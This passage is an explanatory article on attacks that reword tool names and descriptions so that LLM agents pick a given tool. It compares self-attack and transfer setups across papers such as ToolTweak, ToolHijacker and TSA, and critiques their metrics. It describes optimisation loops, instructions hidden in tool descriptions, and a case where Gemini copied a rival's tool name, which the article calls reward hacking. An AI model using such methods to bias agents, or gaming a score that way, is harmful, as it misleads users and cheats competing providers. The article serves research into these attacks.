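# Using the same model as attacker and victim when testing LLM agents with optimised tool descriptions

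## How agents choose tools, and the three model roles in an attack

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools, which are pieces of software that act on the model's output, for example by looking up a forecast, searching a database or sending an email. Several tools can often do the same job, and the agent chooses between them based largely on a short description written by each tool's provider. A provider can therefore get its tool chosen more often by rewording the description, without improving the tool. Researchers measure this weakness by having one model write and revise a description while either the same model or a different one chooses among the tools. The scores from these two setups look alike but measure different things.

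### What the model has to go on

A tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description in ordinary language, and a parameter schema, which lists the tool's inputs and their types. The weather example in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* has the name `get_weather`, one sentence on what the tool retrieves, and a schema with two inputs, the location and the temperature units. The definition does not include the tool's code. When the model chooses a tool, it cannot check whether the tool is fast or accurate, or even whether it does what its description says.

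The software around the model pastes these definitions into the text that the model processes. In OpenAI's system they go into the system message, the block of standing instructions that comes before the user's request, and the developer pays for them by the token like any other input. Formats vary. Qwen models expect XML tags and Llama 3.2 a list in the style of Python code, as Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, note before they abstract from the differences and write the whole input as

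$$p_{\text{sys}} \circ f_{\text{def}}(\mathcal{T}) \circ q$$

Here $p_{\text{sys}}$ is the system prompt, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of available tools, $f_{\text{def}}$ the rule that renders their definitions in the model's own format, and $q$ the user's query; the circle joins strings end to end. The model generates either an ordinary answer or a tool call from this one string. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments. The application then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. A reply can contain more than one tool call.

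A provider's tool description is part of the same stream of text as the developer's instructions and the user's question, and a description attack needs no other access.

### Where the tools come from

This matters because developers increasingly use tools they did not write. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard through which a server can offer tools to any compatible agent. The agent's client program requests the server's list of tools, the server returns their definitions, the model selects a tool, and the client sends the call. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits.

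The official Model Context Protocol page on tools allows a server's list of tools to change, and a client can fetch the new list. The July 2026 version also lets a server state how long a client may keep its copy, according to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A provider can therefore publish a tool, watch how often agents call it, and reword the description later. The protocol also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This helps much more against dangerous actions than against biased choices, because a user asked to approve a call to a working weather service sees nothing wrong with it and may never learn which other services the agent passed over.

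Competing providers list their tools in shared marketplaces. The Model Context Protocol project launched a preview of its official server registry in September 2025, with open-source code so that others could build compatible registries on top of it (Model Context Protocol, 2025). GitHub runs its own registry, where developers can add a server to their setup with one click.

Pasting every tool definition into the context works less well as the catalogue grows. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page of developer documentation, reports that the definitions in a typical five-server setup take up about 55,000 tokens, and that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50. OpenAI suggests having fewer than 20 tools available at the start of a turn. Both companies therefore offer a tool search that loads only a subset of the catalogue. Anthropic's version searches the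 names and descriptions of tools and their arguments, and returns up to five tools by default.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, formally describe tool selection in two steps. A retriever converts the query and each tool's text into vectors, ranks the tools by how similar their vectors are to the query's, and keeps the top $k$. The LLM then chooses from those $k$. A tool's description therefore has to overlap with the query enough for the retriever to keep the tool, and then make the tool look better than the others for the LLM to choose it. Anthropic advises developers to put keywords in their descriptions that match how users describe their tasks. This is sensible advice, but an attacker trying to game the retriever would start with the same technique.

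### Biasing a choice and hiding an instruction

Two different attacks go through the description field, and people often discuss them together.

One attack biases an agent's choice between tools that could all do the job. Sneh and colleagues describe the attacker as a legitimate provider in a marketplace who wants more calls than equally good competitors get. A user who asks for a forecast still receives a correct one, but the other providers lose out, especially where the platform pays by usage. Sneh and colleagues compare the effect to search engine optimisation.

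The other attack hides an instruction in the tool's description for the model to do something the user never asked for, such as reading a private file and passing its contents along. The attacker may not care whether the agent picks the tool. Sneh and colleagues cite work by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, who found in 2025 that text in one tool's description could change how an agent used other tools and cause it to leak secrets and private messages.

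The two kinds of attack are measured differently. An attacker who hides an instruction can succeed with a single leaked password. An attacker who biases choices needs the agent to favour the same tool across many differently worded queries, so the natural measure is a rate. Self-attack scores belong to this second kind. The two kinds can overlap. Shi and colleagues call their method, ToolHijacker, a prompt injection, and its text can give the model a direct order, but they count how often the agent selects the attacker's tool. That measure matters more than the label for the question of which model attacks which.

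### Attacker, feedback and victim

An automated attack on tool selection runs as a loop. A model proposes a name or description for the target tool. The same model or another then chooses among the tools for a batch of queries, and the attacker's software counts how often the target tool is chosen. The writing model receives this count and proposes a new version. When the loop ends, the researchers test the final text.

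The attack combines three model roles. The attacker model $A$ writes and revises the target tool's description. The feedback model $F$ chooses tools during this process, and $A$ uses counts of those choices to revise the description. The victim model $V$ chooses tools in the final test. The test result, $R(A, F, V)$, is the share of test cases in which $V$ picks the target tool with the resulting description.

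The names for these roles vary between papers. Shi and colleagues call the attacker, feedback and victim models the attacker LLM, shadow LLM and target LLM, respectively. Sneh and colleagues name only an attacker and a victim, because in their main experiment the victim also supplies the feedback.

In a self-attack, one model, $M$, fills all three roles, so $A = F = V = M$ and the result is $R(M, M, M)$. "One model" means the same weights, run in separate conversations. The copy of $M$ that chooses tools is not told that another copy wrote one of the descriptions. Only the text of that description passes from the writer to the chooser, and only the count passes back. The researchers may also give the writer sample queries.

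A transfer attack is a test in which a description optimised on one model is tried, unchanged, on another. In the notation, $F \neq V$. That condition leaves the attacker model free, so "transfer" covers more than one arrangement:

| Who does what | Result | Name |
|---|---|---|
| One model in all three roles | $R(M, M, M)$ | Self-attack |
| One model writes and gives feedback, another is the victim | $R(M, M, N)$ | Transfer attack |
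| Three different models | $R(M, N, P)$ | Transfer attack |
| One model writes and is the victim, another gives feedback | $R(M, N, M)$ | Transfer attack, back onto the writer |
| One model writes, another gives feedback and is the victim | $R(M, N, N)$ | Direct attack by a different model |

In the last row, the loop tuned the text on the victim itself, so nothing had to carry over from one tool-choosing model to another. The row is easy to mistake for transfer because the writer and victim are different models.

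Attackers often cannot query the victim, so they have to use a stand-in model as $F$, which papers call a surrogate or shadow model. For example, Shi and colleagues use Llama-3.3-70B as both writer and stand-in in one version of their attack, then test the result on eight LLMs. The tests on the seven LLMs other than Llama-3.3-70B belong in the second row of the table.

### Counting the choices

$R$ can stand for either of two measures. One is the selection rate, the share of user queries for which the agent chooses the target tool. Because some models can call several tools in one reply, Sneh and colleagues count only the first call.

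The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent chooses or invokes the attacker's tool. In Shi and colleagues' tests, each case gives an agent one of 100 wordings of a task, such as asking for the weather, after the attacker has added a tool to the library. They also report an attack hit rate, the share of cases in which the retriever's top $k$ includes the attacker's tool. An agent cannot choose a tool that the retriever left out, so the success rate is the hit rate multiplied by the share of those hits in which the LLM chose the tool. A low success rate can therefore mean that the retriever rarely returned the tool or that the LLM rarely chose it when it was returned.

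A selection rate means little without a baseline. Sneh and colleagues gave their agents five real tools for each of ten tasks, including weather forecasting and email validation, with 100 queries per task. If the agent calls exactly one of the five tools on every query, the five selection rates add up to 100%, so the baseline is their average, 20%. The average would be 20% even if the agent sent every query to the same tool, so it does not show that the agent is indifferent between the tools.

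Before any attack, the measured averages ranged from 18.9% to 20.2% across six models. They fall below 20% when the agent fails to produce a valid call, and can be slightly above it because model output varies from run to run even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness.

Even before an attack, a model can choose a particular tool much more or less often than average. Sneh and colleagues gave two small models a pair of tools that were identical except that one name ended in "1" and the other in "2". A model with no preference would have chosen each tool 50% of the time. Averaged over both orders of presentation, Qwen2.5-7B chose the tool numbered 1 in 72.6% of cases and Llama3.2-3B in 65.6%. Qwen 2.5 also strongly preferred whichever tool came first in the list, so the researchers shuffled the list in their main experiments.

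A tool that starts at 70% has less room to rise than one that starts at 5%. To allow for this, the same authors also report a normalised improvement, the gain divided by the room that was available:

$$\frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{100 - \text{rate before}}$$

A rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 70% to 85% both come out as one half.

An attack success rate has no such ready-made baseline. It depends on how many suitable competing tools reach the shortlist and on how often the agent would have picked the new tool with a plain description. An 85% success rate from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with an 80% selection rate from another.

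### Five weather tools

In an invented example, five weather tools return the same data from the same source. An agent running model $M$ answers 100 queries, such as whether it will rain in Oslo tomorrow, and calls one tool for each. The target tool has the description "Gives the weather for a city." $M$ picks it 14 times.

A second copy of $M$ receives the five definitions, the count of 14 and a request to revise the description. It writes: "Gives current temperature, wind and rain for a city, and an hourly forecast for the next two days." This is true of all five tools. The agent runs the 100 queries again. Then a different model, $N$, answers the same queries, once with the old description and once with the new one.

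| Description of the target tool | Chosen by $M$ | Chosen by $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Revised by $M$ after seeing $M$'s count | 41 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

The self-attack result $R(M, M, M)$ is 41% and the transfer result $R(M, M, N)$ is 33%. Comparing only these rates overstates the transfer, because $N$ already chose the tool more often than $M$ before the revision. The revision raised the rate by 27 points on $M$ and 7 on $N$, or 31% and 9% of the largest possible gain for each. With only 100 queries per run, a gain of 7 points is about one standard error if the runs count as independent samples, so the revision may have had no effect on $N$.

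The table does not establish that $M$ is especially good at writing descriptions that $M$ will choose. $M$ may write good descriptions in general, and $N$'s choices may be hard to change. Perhaps the count of 14 showed that the chooser was passing over a vague description, in which case any competent writer with the same count would have done as well. Or $M$ may choose any description with more detail, whoever wrote it.

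It would help to do another run in which $N$ writes the revision from $M$'s count and the result is tested on $M$, giving $R(N, M, M)$. Only the writer changes. If the result is again near 41%, it made little difference that $M$ wrote the text for itself. If it is 20%, the choice of writer mattered, though $N$ might just be the weaker writer. A self-attack score alone can't show which of the three roles made it high.

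## One model as attacker and victim

*ToolTweak*, the October 2025 paper by Sneh and colleagues, is the main study that puts one model in all three roles by design. They assume a provider that can freely reword a tool's name and description but cannot change its parameter schema, which the platform fixes. The provider can read the definition of every competing tool. The platform gives it usage statistics, including how often agents call its tool compared with rival tools, and a sample of users' queries. The provider may not know which model the agents run on.

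The main experiment doesn't fit that last assumption very well, because an attacker who doesn't know the agents' model can choose the same one only by luck. Some developers disclose which model their product uses, so a match is possible in practice. Still, a self-attack score reflects a better-informed attacker than the one in the paper's threat model.

### The objective and the loop

The provider wants the name and description with the highest total chance of a call over all the queries. With a single model $M$ as the agent, the objective is

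$$\arg\max_{t=(p_n,\,p_d)} \; \sum_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{P}_M\Big( f_{\text{call}}(t) \;\Big|\; p_{\text{sys}} \circ f_{\text{def}}(\mathcal{T} \cup \{t\}) \circ q \Big)$$

Here $t$ is the target tool, with name $p_n$ and description $p_d$, and $\mathcal{T}$ now contains only its rivals. $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of queries, and $f_{\text{call}}(t)$ is the text of a call to the target. $\mathbb{P}_M$ is the probability that $M$ produces that call given the system prompt, the tool definitions and the query. Dividing the sum by the number of queries gives the expected selection rate.

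There are far too many possible names and descriptions to try them all, so the attack searches by trial and error. One round goes like this:

1. The agent answers the 100 queries for a task one at a time, choosing from the target tool and its rivals in shuffled order.
2. The researchers' software counts how many of the 100 queries led to a first call to the target. That share is the selection rate, $S_R$.
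3. The software adds the current name, the description and $S_R$ to a running history, $\mathcal{C}$.
4. The attacker model reads the history and all the tool definitions, then proposes a new name and description with a short explanation. The target tool carries the new text into the next round.

After $K = 10$ rounds, the software keeps the version with the highest $S_R$. In a self-attack, $M$ also writes the proposals in step 4, so it determines the scores of its own proposals.

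Round 1 scores the provider's original text, so ten rounds test only nine rewrites, and the tenth proposal never gets a score. Since the original is one of the candidates, the best rate can't be lower than the original rate. Sneh and colleagues count an attack as successful if the best rate is higher than the original rate. This criterion is easy to meet, because random variation between rounds will often be enough to produce a higher rate.

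The loop adapts an older method called PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) introduced PAIR to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safety training should prevent. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a separate judge classifies the answer as a jailbreak or not. If it isn't one, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The search stops at the first jailbreak.

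ToolTweak doesn't need a judge, because the software records which tool the agent called. This removes a source of error. Llama Guard, the judge that Chao and colleagues used, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 76% of their test items and missed 47% of the jailbreaks. However, ToolTweak makes 100 calls where PAIR makes one, because one answer can show that a jailbreak worked, but one tool call is very weak evidence about a selection rate.

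### Tools, queries and settings

The tools are real web services from ToolBench, a public collection built from the RapidAPI marketplace. Sneh and colleagues took their tasks from a benchmark in *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which was built to study how agents choose between equivalent tools when nobody is attacking. Several people at Oxford and Microsoft worked on both papers.

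The ten tasks are converting addresses to coordinates, converting coordinates to addresses, retrieving news, geolocating IP addresses, looking up domains, validating emails, analysing sentiment, detecting languages, generating QR codes and forecasting weather. Sneh and colleagues converted all the definitions to one format and shortened the names to at most 64 characters, because several commercial services reject longer ones.

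Each of the ten tasks has five tools, which take turns as the target, so there are 50 attacks per model. A model's headline figure averages those 50 attacks, so it mixes tools the agent already favoured with tools it hardly ever called. These differences are large. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's calls would have to move to another tool for all five to be used equally. Averaged over the ten tasks, this share ranged from 25% to 37% across seven models.

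Sneh and colleagues ran the agent at temperature 0 and the attacker at 0.5, because at 0 the attacker eventually got stuck on the same proposal, and at 0.7 or above it often broke the required output format. They gave the agent no system prompt of their own.

Shuffling the tool order controls for position only loosely. Blankenstein and colleagues controlled for it more tightly by running each query five times and rotating the list so that every tool came first once. With one shuffled run per query, the target comes first in about 20 of the 100 runs, give or take four, and this number can change between rounds. If the agent prefers the first tool, the same description will therefore get somewhat different scores in different rounds.

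The reported figure is the highest of ten measurements. The experiment used the same 100 queries to guide the rewriting and to produce the final score, and kept no separate queries for a final test.

A rough calculation indicates how much this could inflate the results. Suppose rewriting had no effect and the agent chose the target 20% of the time. With 100 independent queries, the standard error would be four percentage points, and the highest of ten such measurements would average about 26%. Luck alone probably added less than six points, since the agent answered the same queries at temperature 0 in every round. The calculation doesn't account for the fact that a description may fit these 100 queries better than it would fit new ones.

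### Results for the six models

Sneh and colleagues ran GPT-OSS, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 on their own machines and used the other three models through their developers' services. The "after" column gives the best selection rate over the ten rounds, averaged over the 50 tools.

| Model in all three roles | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 61.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 54.6 |
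| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 29.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 14.2 |

The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-OSS are far too large to be luck. Llama's gain is small enough that picking the best of ten rounds could account for a noticeable part of it.

Each row of the table uses a different model both to write the descriptions and to act as the agent, so the table doesn't reliably rank the models by how easily they can be manipulated. Llama's 34% could mean that its choices are hard to shift or that it writes weak descriptions.

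The loop also doesn't seem to find the best available text. Adding four fixed sentences of praise, adapted from *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), to the end of each target's description produced higher rates than the loop on five of the six models.

It would help to test different attackers against the same victim, as Chao and colleagues did in a small jailbreaking experiment. Their victim was Vicuna-13B, an open model, which they tried to jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. Their attack method, PAIR, succeeded on 78% of the requests when Vicuna was also the attacker. With the larger Mixtral model as attacker, it succeeded on 88% and needed half as many queries per success. With GPT-3.5 it succeeded on only 69%, which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to GPT-3.5's safety training.

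So a self-attack beat one outside attacker and lost to another. The test covered only one victim model, and jailbreaking differs from tool selection, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's own attack is the strongest it can face.

### Where the gain comes from

Sneh and colleagues tracked the best selection rate found so far after each round. For every model except Llama 3.1, this rate jumped at round 2, the first round with a rewritten description, and then rose much more slowly. DeepSeek gained up to 20 more points after that by round 10, so its first rewrite must have raised the average to at least about 60%, achieving at least about two-thirds of the total gain.

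Even the slow rise afterwards should be partly discounted, because the best rate so far can't go down. It will creep up through luck even if the later rewrites are no better than the first.

When the attacker writes the first new version, it has the rivals' definitions, some sample queries and the result for the original text, but no information about how the agent responds to the attacker's own writing. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from a competent rewrite, and much less from fitting the text to the agent over many rounds. If that's right, an advantage from using the same model on both sides would have to come mainly from how the model writes by default, because the loop has provided little information about the agent.

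Chao and colleagues found a similar pattern with PAIR, where jailbreaks were most likely to appear in the first or second query, with diminishing returns after that.

In *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found the same thing when optimising descriptions for a harmless purpose. They worked on a workplace assistant that routes queries to specialised functions, called skills, such as email or calendar scheduling. They also ran larger tests on ToolBench, with separate queries for training and validation. Their measure, F1, falls both when a tool misses queries it should handle and when it is given queries it shouldn't.

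In the ToolBench tests where the system first had to retrieve candidate tools, one rewrite based on all the training errors raised F1 on the validation queries by 4.45 points. Ten rounds of rewriting raised it by 4.65 points and thirty rounds by 5.07. These gains can't be compared in size with ToolTweak's, because an attacker loses nothing by attracting the wrong queries. But the validation queries were held out, so the early gain here didn't come only from fitting the test.

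Sneh and colleagues also varied what the attacker could see. They ran these tests only on DeepSeek, because it was easy to influence and good at writing influential descriptions.

| What the attacker received, besides usage statistics | Selection rate on DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Ten example queries and all five tool definitions | 81.6% |
| Two example queries | about 74.4% |
| Its own tool's definition but no rivals' | about 73% |
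| No queries, no rival tools and not its own full schema | about 60% |

In the last row, DeepSeek roughly tripled the average tool's selection rate without knowing what users ask or what the competing tools look like. That information added about 20 points, or a third of the full gain.

The example queries came from the 100 that the agent answered in the test. Some of the seven-point difference between two and ten examples may therefore come from seeing part of the test, and some from a better idea of what users want.

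All four ablation conditions include the usage statistics, so the table can't show how much the feedback contributed. A useful comparison would be to have DeepSeek write nine descriptions without seeing any scores, test them all and keep the best. If the best one also came close to 80%, the feedback would matter very little and the loop would mostly be a way of drawing several samples. A much lower result would mean that the feedback helps substantially.

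### When Gemini copied a rival's name

In one run, Gemini rewrote a geocoding tool's description several times without raising its selection rate above 0%. It then gave the tool the same name as one of the rivals that the agent kept choosing. The API rejected the duplicate name, so the researchers went back to the last valid one. Sneh and colleagues say such cases were rare. They describe this one as reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score works instead of doing the intended task.

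The copied name could have inflated the measured selection rate. The agent calls a tool by its name, so software that matches calls by name alone could have counted the rival's calls as Gemini's, even if the agent didn't prefer Gemini's description. In this kind of evaluation, evaluators therefore have to check that every proposed name is unique before counting calls.

Outside a controlled test, a duplicate tool name may be a security problem. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) examines agents that use the Model Context Protocol through client software with no mandatory way to tie a chosen tool to the intended provider. A request meant for one provider can then reach another.

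The attacker seems to have received more detailed feedback than the paper's algorithm specifies. In the algorithm, the history contains only the target tool's past names, descriptions and selection rates, but Gemini's explanation names the rival tools that the agent had been choosing. A provider could get the same information only if the platform disclosed which rival tools agents chose.

In its note, Gemini refers to the agent as "the LLM". It worked out what the agent favoured from the agent's past choices, as it could have done with any other model. One note isn't enough to rule out that Gemini's descriptions also suited the agent for reasons Gemini didn't mention.

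### Evidence from newer models

Sneh and colleagues promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, but no release or direct replication appears to have followed. The figures for the six models, three of which were small enough to run locally, therefore still rest on a single study from 2025. Others could repeat most of the experiment, because the benchmark from Blankenstein and colleagues is public.

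Related experiments suggest that newer models remain sensitive to descriptions. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) reports tests in which agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose between an original skill and a copy with a manipulated description. All four manipulation strategies made the agent more likely to choose the altered copy. Because these were choices between two versions of one skill, an agent with no preference would pick the altered copy half the time, and the rates can't be compared with ToolTweak's.

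Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They changed one part of a tool's definition at a time, without optimising it, and measured how the agent's choices shifted. Descriptions that explained the tool's parameters or return values tended to attract more calls. The effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task, and positive in all 21.

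The parameter schema, which ToolTweak keeps fixed, had the largest effect. Renaming one input of an email tool from `to` to `recipient_id` cut the tool's selection rate to between 1% and 10% when it competed with an otherwise equivalent tool. An agent with no preference would have chosen it 50% of the time.

This may help explain why some of ToolTweak's targets hardly improved. Sneh and colleagues noticed that the tools in one task had large, complicated schemas and that Gemini struggled to produce valid calls to them. Rewording the description can't fix that. ToolTweak may also understate what a provider can do on the Model Context Protocol, where providers write their own schemas and could optimise those too.

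Sneh and colleagues conclude that tool names have a strong influence, while Li and colleagues found weak effects that varied between models. But Li and colleagues compared ordinary names that developers already use, whereas ToolTweak's attacker could invent a name that implied the tool was superior. ToolTweak also changed the name and description together, so its main results don't show how much each contributed.

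### Cost and access

A full attack on one tool takes 1,000 agent calls, in ten rounds of 100 queries, and about ten calls to the attacker model. Attacking all 50 tools takes 50,000 agent calls per model, or 300,000 for the six models, before any ablations, transfer tests or tests of the paraphrasing defence. For comparison, PAIR in its standard setting makes at most 90 queries for each harmful request.

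Stopping after the first rewrite would reduce the number of agent calls to 200 per tool, half of them to score the original text. On DeepSeek, that would keep about two-thirds of the gain. Using fewer queries per round would also save money but make the scores noisier. At a selection rate of 50%, the standard error is five points with 100 queries and ten points with 25, which makes it hard to tell two good descriptions apart.

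Researchers pay for all these calls. The provider in ToolTweak's threat model would not, because users' ordinary requests would supply the agent calls and the platform would do the counting. Sneh and colleagues compare this to A/B testing, in which a company tries different versions of a page and keeps the best performer. The provider would pay for little more than the ten rewrites, but each round would have to wait until enough users had asked a relevant question. The mix of queries and rival tools could also change in the meantime, whereas the experiment keeps both fixed.

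The usage statistics are harder to obtain. A provider that runs its own server can count the calls it receives, but it can't calculate its selection rate because it doesn't see the queries for which the agent chose another tool. The company operating the agent sees both the calls and those queries, and a marketplace that relays the calls might too. Zhou and colleagues were in the operator's position, with a set of labelled queries and a record of where the assistant sent each one. An independent provider would need someone else to share such data.

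A later paper, *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026), describes an attacker who can change only their own published text, which consists of a skill description and reusable prompts for users to copy. This attacker needs less access to the system, but needs a user to install the skill and reuse one of the prompts.

A provider without platform data could also build a private version of the test by copying its competitors' public definitions, generating plausible queries and paying for the 1,000 agent calls. This is close to what the researchers did, since their queries were generated too. If the provider knows which model the agent runs on and can buy access to it, it can run the whole self-attack before publishing anything. Otherwise it has to optimise the description on a different model and hope it also works on the agent's model.

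## Optimising against a stand-in model

An attacker who can't query the agent's model has to optimise the description on an imitation of the agent and publish it without testing it on the real one. Besides a stand-in model, the imitation needs its own queries, competing tools and sometimes a retriever, because the attacker may not have seen the real ones.

### ToolHijacker imitates the whole agent

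Shi and colleagues call this the no-box setting. Their attacker knows which task to target, such as answering questions about the weather, and can read the platform's public rules for writing tool definitions. The attacker can't read the other tools in the library, see which tools or how many the retriever returns, or query the retriever or the LLM.

ToolHijacker invents a replacement for each missing part. An LLM makes up five queries for the task. For each query, four made-up tools play the competitors that a retriever might return, and the attacker's tool is the fifth. The attacker then looks for the tool definition $d_t$ that wins most often in this imitation:

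$$\max_{d_t} \; \frac{1}{m'} \sum_{i=1}^{m'} \mathbb{I}\Big( F\big(q_i,\ \text{Top-}k'(q_i;\, D' \cup \{d_t\})\big) = d_t \Big)$$

Here $q_1, \dots, q_{m'}$ are the invented queries, $D'$ is the invented library, and $\text{Top-}k'$ is the imitation retriever's shortlist of $k'$ tools. $F$ is the feedback model, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when $F$ chooses the attacker's tool and 0 otherwise. The result is a selection rate, as in ToolTweak, but it is computed without any output from the real agent.

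Shi and colleagues write the tool's name by hand and split its description into two parts, which they optimise separately. The first part is for the retriever. In the gradient-free version of the attack, an LLM reads the five queries and describes a tool that could answer all of them. This needs no access to any retriever, because a description of what a tool does tends to resemble the questions it can answer.

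The second part is for the LLM that makes the choice. It starts as a sentence instructing the agent to pick the tool, and a tree search then revises it:

1. The attacker model writes two variants of the current text.
2. The feedback model answers all five queries with each variant in place.
3. If a variant wins all five, the search stops.
4. Otherwise the software keeps the best variants, up to ten, and gives the attacker model their scores and the feedback model's answers. The attacker model writes two new variants of each.

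If no variant succeeds in every test within ten rounds, the best one becomes the starting point for a new search built around the next invented query. Throughout the search, the software always places the attacker's tool on the shortlist, on the assumption that the first part of the description will get it there in practice.

Shi and colleagues tested the two parts separately on one task, with GPT-4o as the victim and shortlists of five tools. The attack success rate was 99% with the whole description. With only the second part, the retriever returned the tool for 65% of queries and the agent chose it for 63%, so the agent nearly always chose the tool when it was on the shortlist.

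With only the first part of ToolHijacker's description, the retriever always returned the tool, but the agent chose it just 5% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. So a tool with a competent, general description written by an LLM did worse here than an average tool. This is consistent with ToolTweak's large gain from the first rewrite. ToolTweak's rewrites were meant to make the tool attractive, and its attacker model had access to the rival definitions, while the first part of ToolHijacker's description only has to match the queries.

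### One model on both sides of the imitation

In the gradient-free version, Llama-3.3-70B both writes the tool description and gives feedback on it, so the optimisation is a self-attack on an imitation agent. The final test on Llama-3.3-70B is also a self-attack, since the same model wrote the description. This test is cleaner than ToolTweak's in one respect, because neither the queries nor the competing tools were used to optimise the description.

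The attacker model may have had little chance to adapt to the feedback model, though. Shi and colleagues report that on one task, with two variants per round, the search took 12 calls, counting calls to both models. The first round alone needs 12 calls, two to write the variants and ten to test them, so the search ended after one round.

The totals for three, four and five variants also correspond to a single round. The search went further only with one variant per round, when it took 30 calls over five rounds. So on this task, the tree search with its usual settings never grew a second layer or pruned anything. Llama's first two attempts included one that Llama chose every time.

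This matches the early gains in ToolTweak. A harder task could need a longer search and leave more room for adaptation. A search that never succeeds would take 4,500 calls under the published settings.

Shi and colleagues also have a gradient-based version, which replaces individual tokens instead of asking a model to rewrite sentences. It uses the gradients of the stand-in, Llama-3-8B, to find replacements that make the stand-in more likely to output the tool's name, and penalises text that reads unnaturally. After initialisation, it has no attacker model in the sense used for the other attacks, so it is not a self-attack even when Llama-3-8B is the victim. Over 400 iterations, it fits the description to the stand-in much more closely than the sentence-rewriting version does.

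The two versions also differ in how many invented queries they need. With GPT-4o as the victim, the gradient-free version succeeded at least 92% of the time, even with one invented query. The gradient-based version succeeded 32% of the time with one and 98% with seven.

### TSA uses a small writer and a large stand-in

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) uses Qwen3-8B to write the tool descriptions and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B to provide feedback. In its attack, TSA, the attacker publishes a copy of one particular legitimate tool and wants agents to choose it over the original. The copy appears to do the same job but could also do something harmful.

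The attacker can't query the victim or see its users' queries, but can collect public tool definitions, including the one they want to copy. The attacker's description has to stay close in meaning to the original and read naturally. TSA measures naturalness by perplexity, a score of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model it uses is GPT-2, which is old and small.

Qwen3-8B first writes ten descriptions based on the original. Eight end with a sentence urging the agent to pick the tool, and two leave it out so that the search can also find descriptions that work without it. For each description, the feedback model then chooses between the original tool, the copy and several unrelated tools.

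ToolTweak's attacker model receives a selection rate. TSA's receives one of four outcomes for each candidate, and its next instruction depends on which one:

| The feedback model chose | What the attacker model does next |
|---|---|
| The copy | Makes small changes, or none if the text already reads naturally enough |
| The original tool | Rewrites the text, more heavily after repeated failures |
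| An unrelated tool | Blends the text with an earlier description that worked |
| No tool | Pulls the text back towards the task, using descriptions that worked |

The last two outcomes suggest that the description has drifted from the user's task. A plain selection rate would count every outcome except the first as the same failure.

The outcome alone doesn't show which words made the difference. TSA therefore also gives the attacker model earlier successful and failed descriptions, labelled with their outcomes and perplexity scores. Dai and colleagues call these contrastive examples. They included the failures because the attacker model otherwise kept producing text similar to descriptions that had already failed.

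After each round in which at least one candidate succeeds, the software discards the unsuccessful ones and changes the query and the unrelated tools. The search ends after three such rounds in a row. The published algorithm then returns the successful description with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most natural text, even if it won only once. ToolTweak and ToolHijacker both favour the description with the most wins. A TSA score may therefore understate how effective a description its search could find.

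### What TSA's ablation measures

Dai and colleagues tested partial versions of TSA with Llama-3.3-70B as both feedback model and victim:

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Base: rephrase every time, whatever the outcome | 40% |
| Base, with the size of changes adjusted to progress | 45% |
| The same, with successful examples only | 48.33% |
| The same, with successful and failed examples | 56.66% |
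| Full TSA without adjusting the size of changes | 74.46% |
| Full TSA | 88.65% |

The rise from 40% to 88.65% does not measure the effect of better feedback alone. The base version also optimised for a single query with an unchanging set of tools, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge causes overfitting. The largest step in the table, from 56.66% to 88.65%, introduces several queries, changing tool sets and other parts of the method at once.

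The rows also seem to come from tests of different sizes. The last two percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 141, while the first four fit 60 cases but not 141. With 60 cases, adding the failed examples gained five successes, and each rate has a standard error of more than six points, so the evidence that failed examples help is weak. The 14-point drop from removing the adjustment in the full version is more convincing.

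The base version's 40% success rate may be no better than an exact copy of each tool would have achieved. With no attack, Llama chose the correct tool for 81.7% of the queries in TSABench, the benchmark that Dai and colleagues built from real Model Context Protocol servers. If an exact copy had taken half of those choices, its success rate would have been about 41%.

The same reasoning makes another result look stronger. TSA's success rate fell from 88.65% to 75.88% when three legitimate tools could each do the job. But an even split among four suitable tools would have given it 25% at most, compared with 50% in the main test, so the attack beat its baseline by a wider margin.

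### A self-attack that lost to a smaller writer

Dai and colleagues also ran ToolHijacker on their own tasks, with ten tools available to the agent. Llama-3.3-70B was the feedback model and the victim for both ToolHijacker and TSA. ToolHijacker also used Llama as the writer, which made it a self-attack, while TSA used Qwen3-8B.

| Writer and method | TSABench | MetaTool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, with ToolHijacker | 75.17% | 82.97% |
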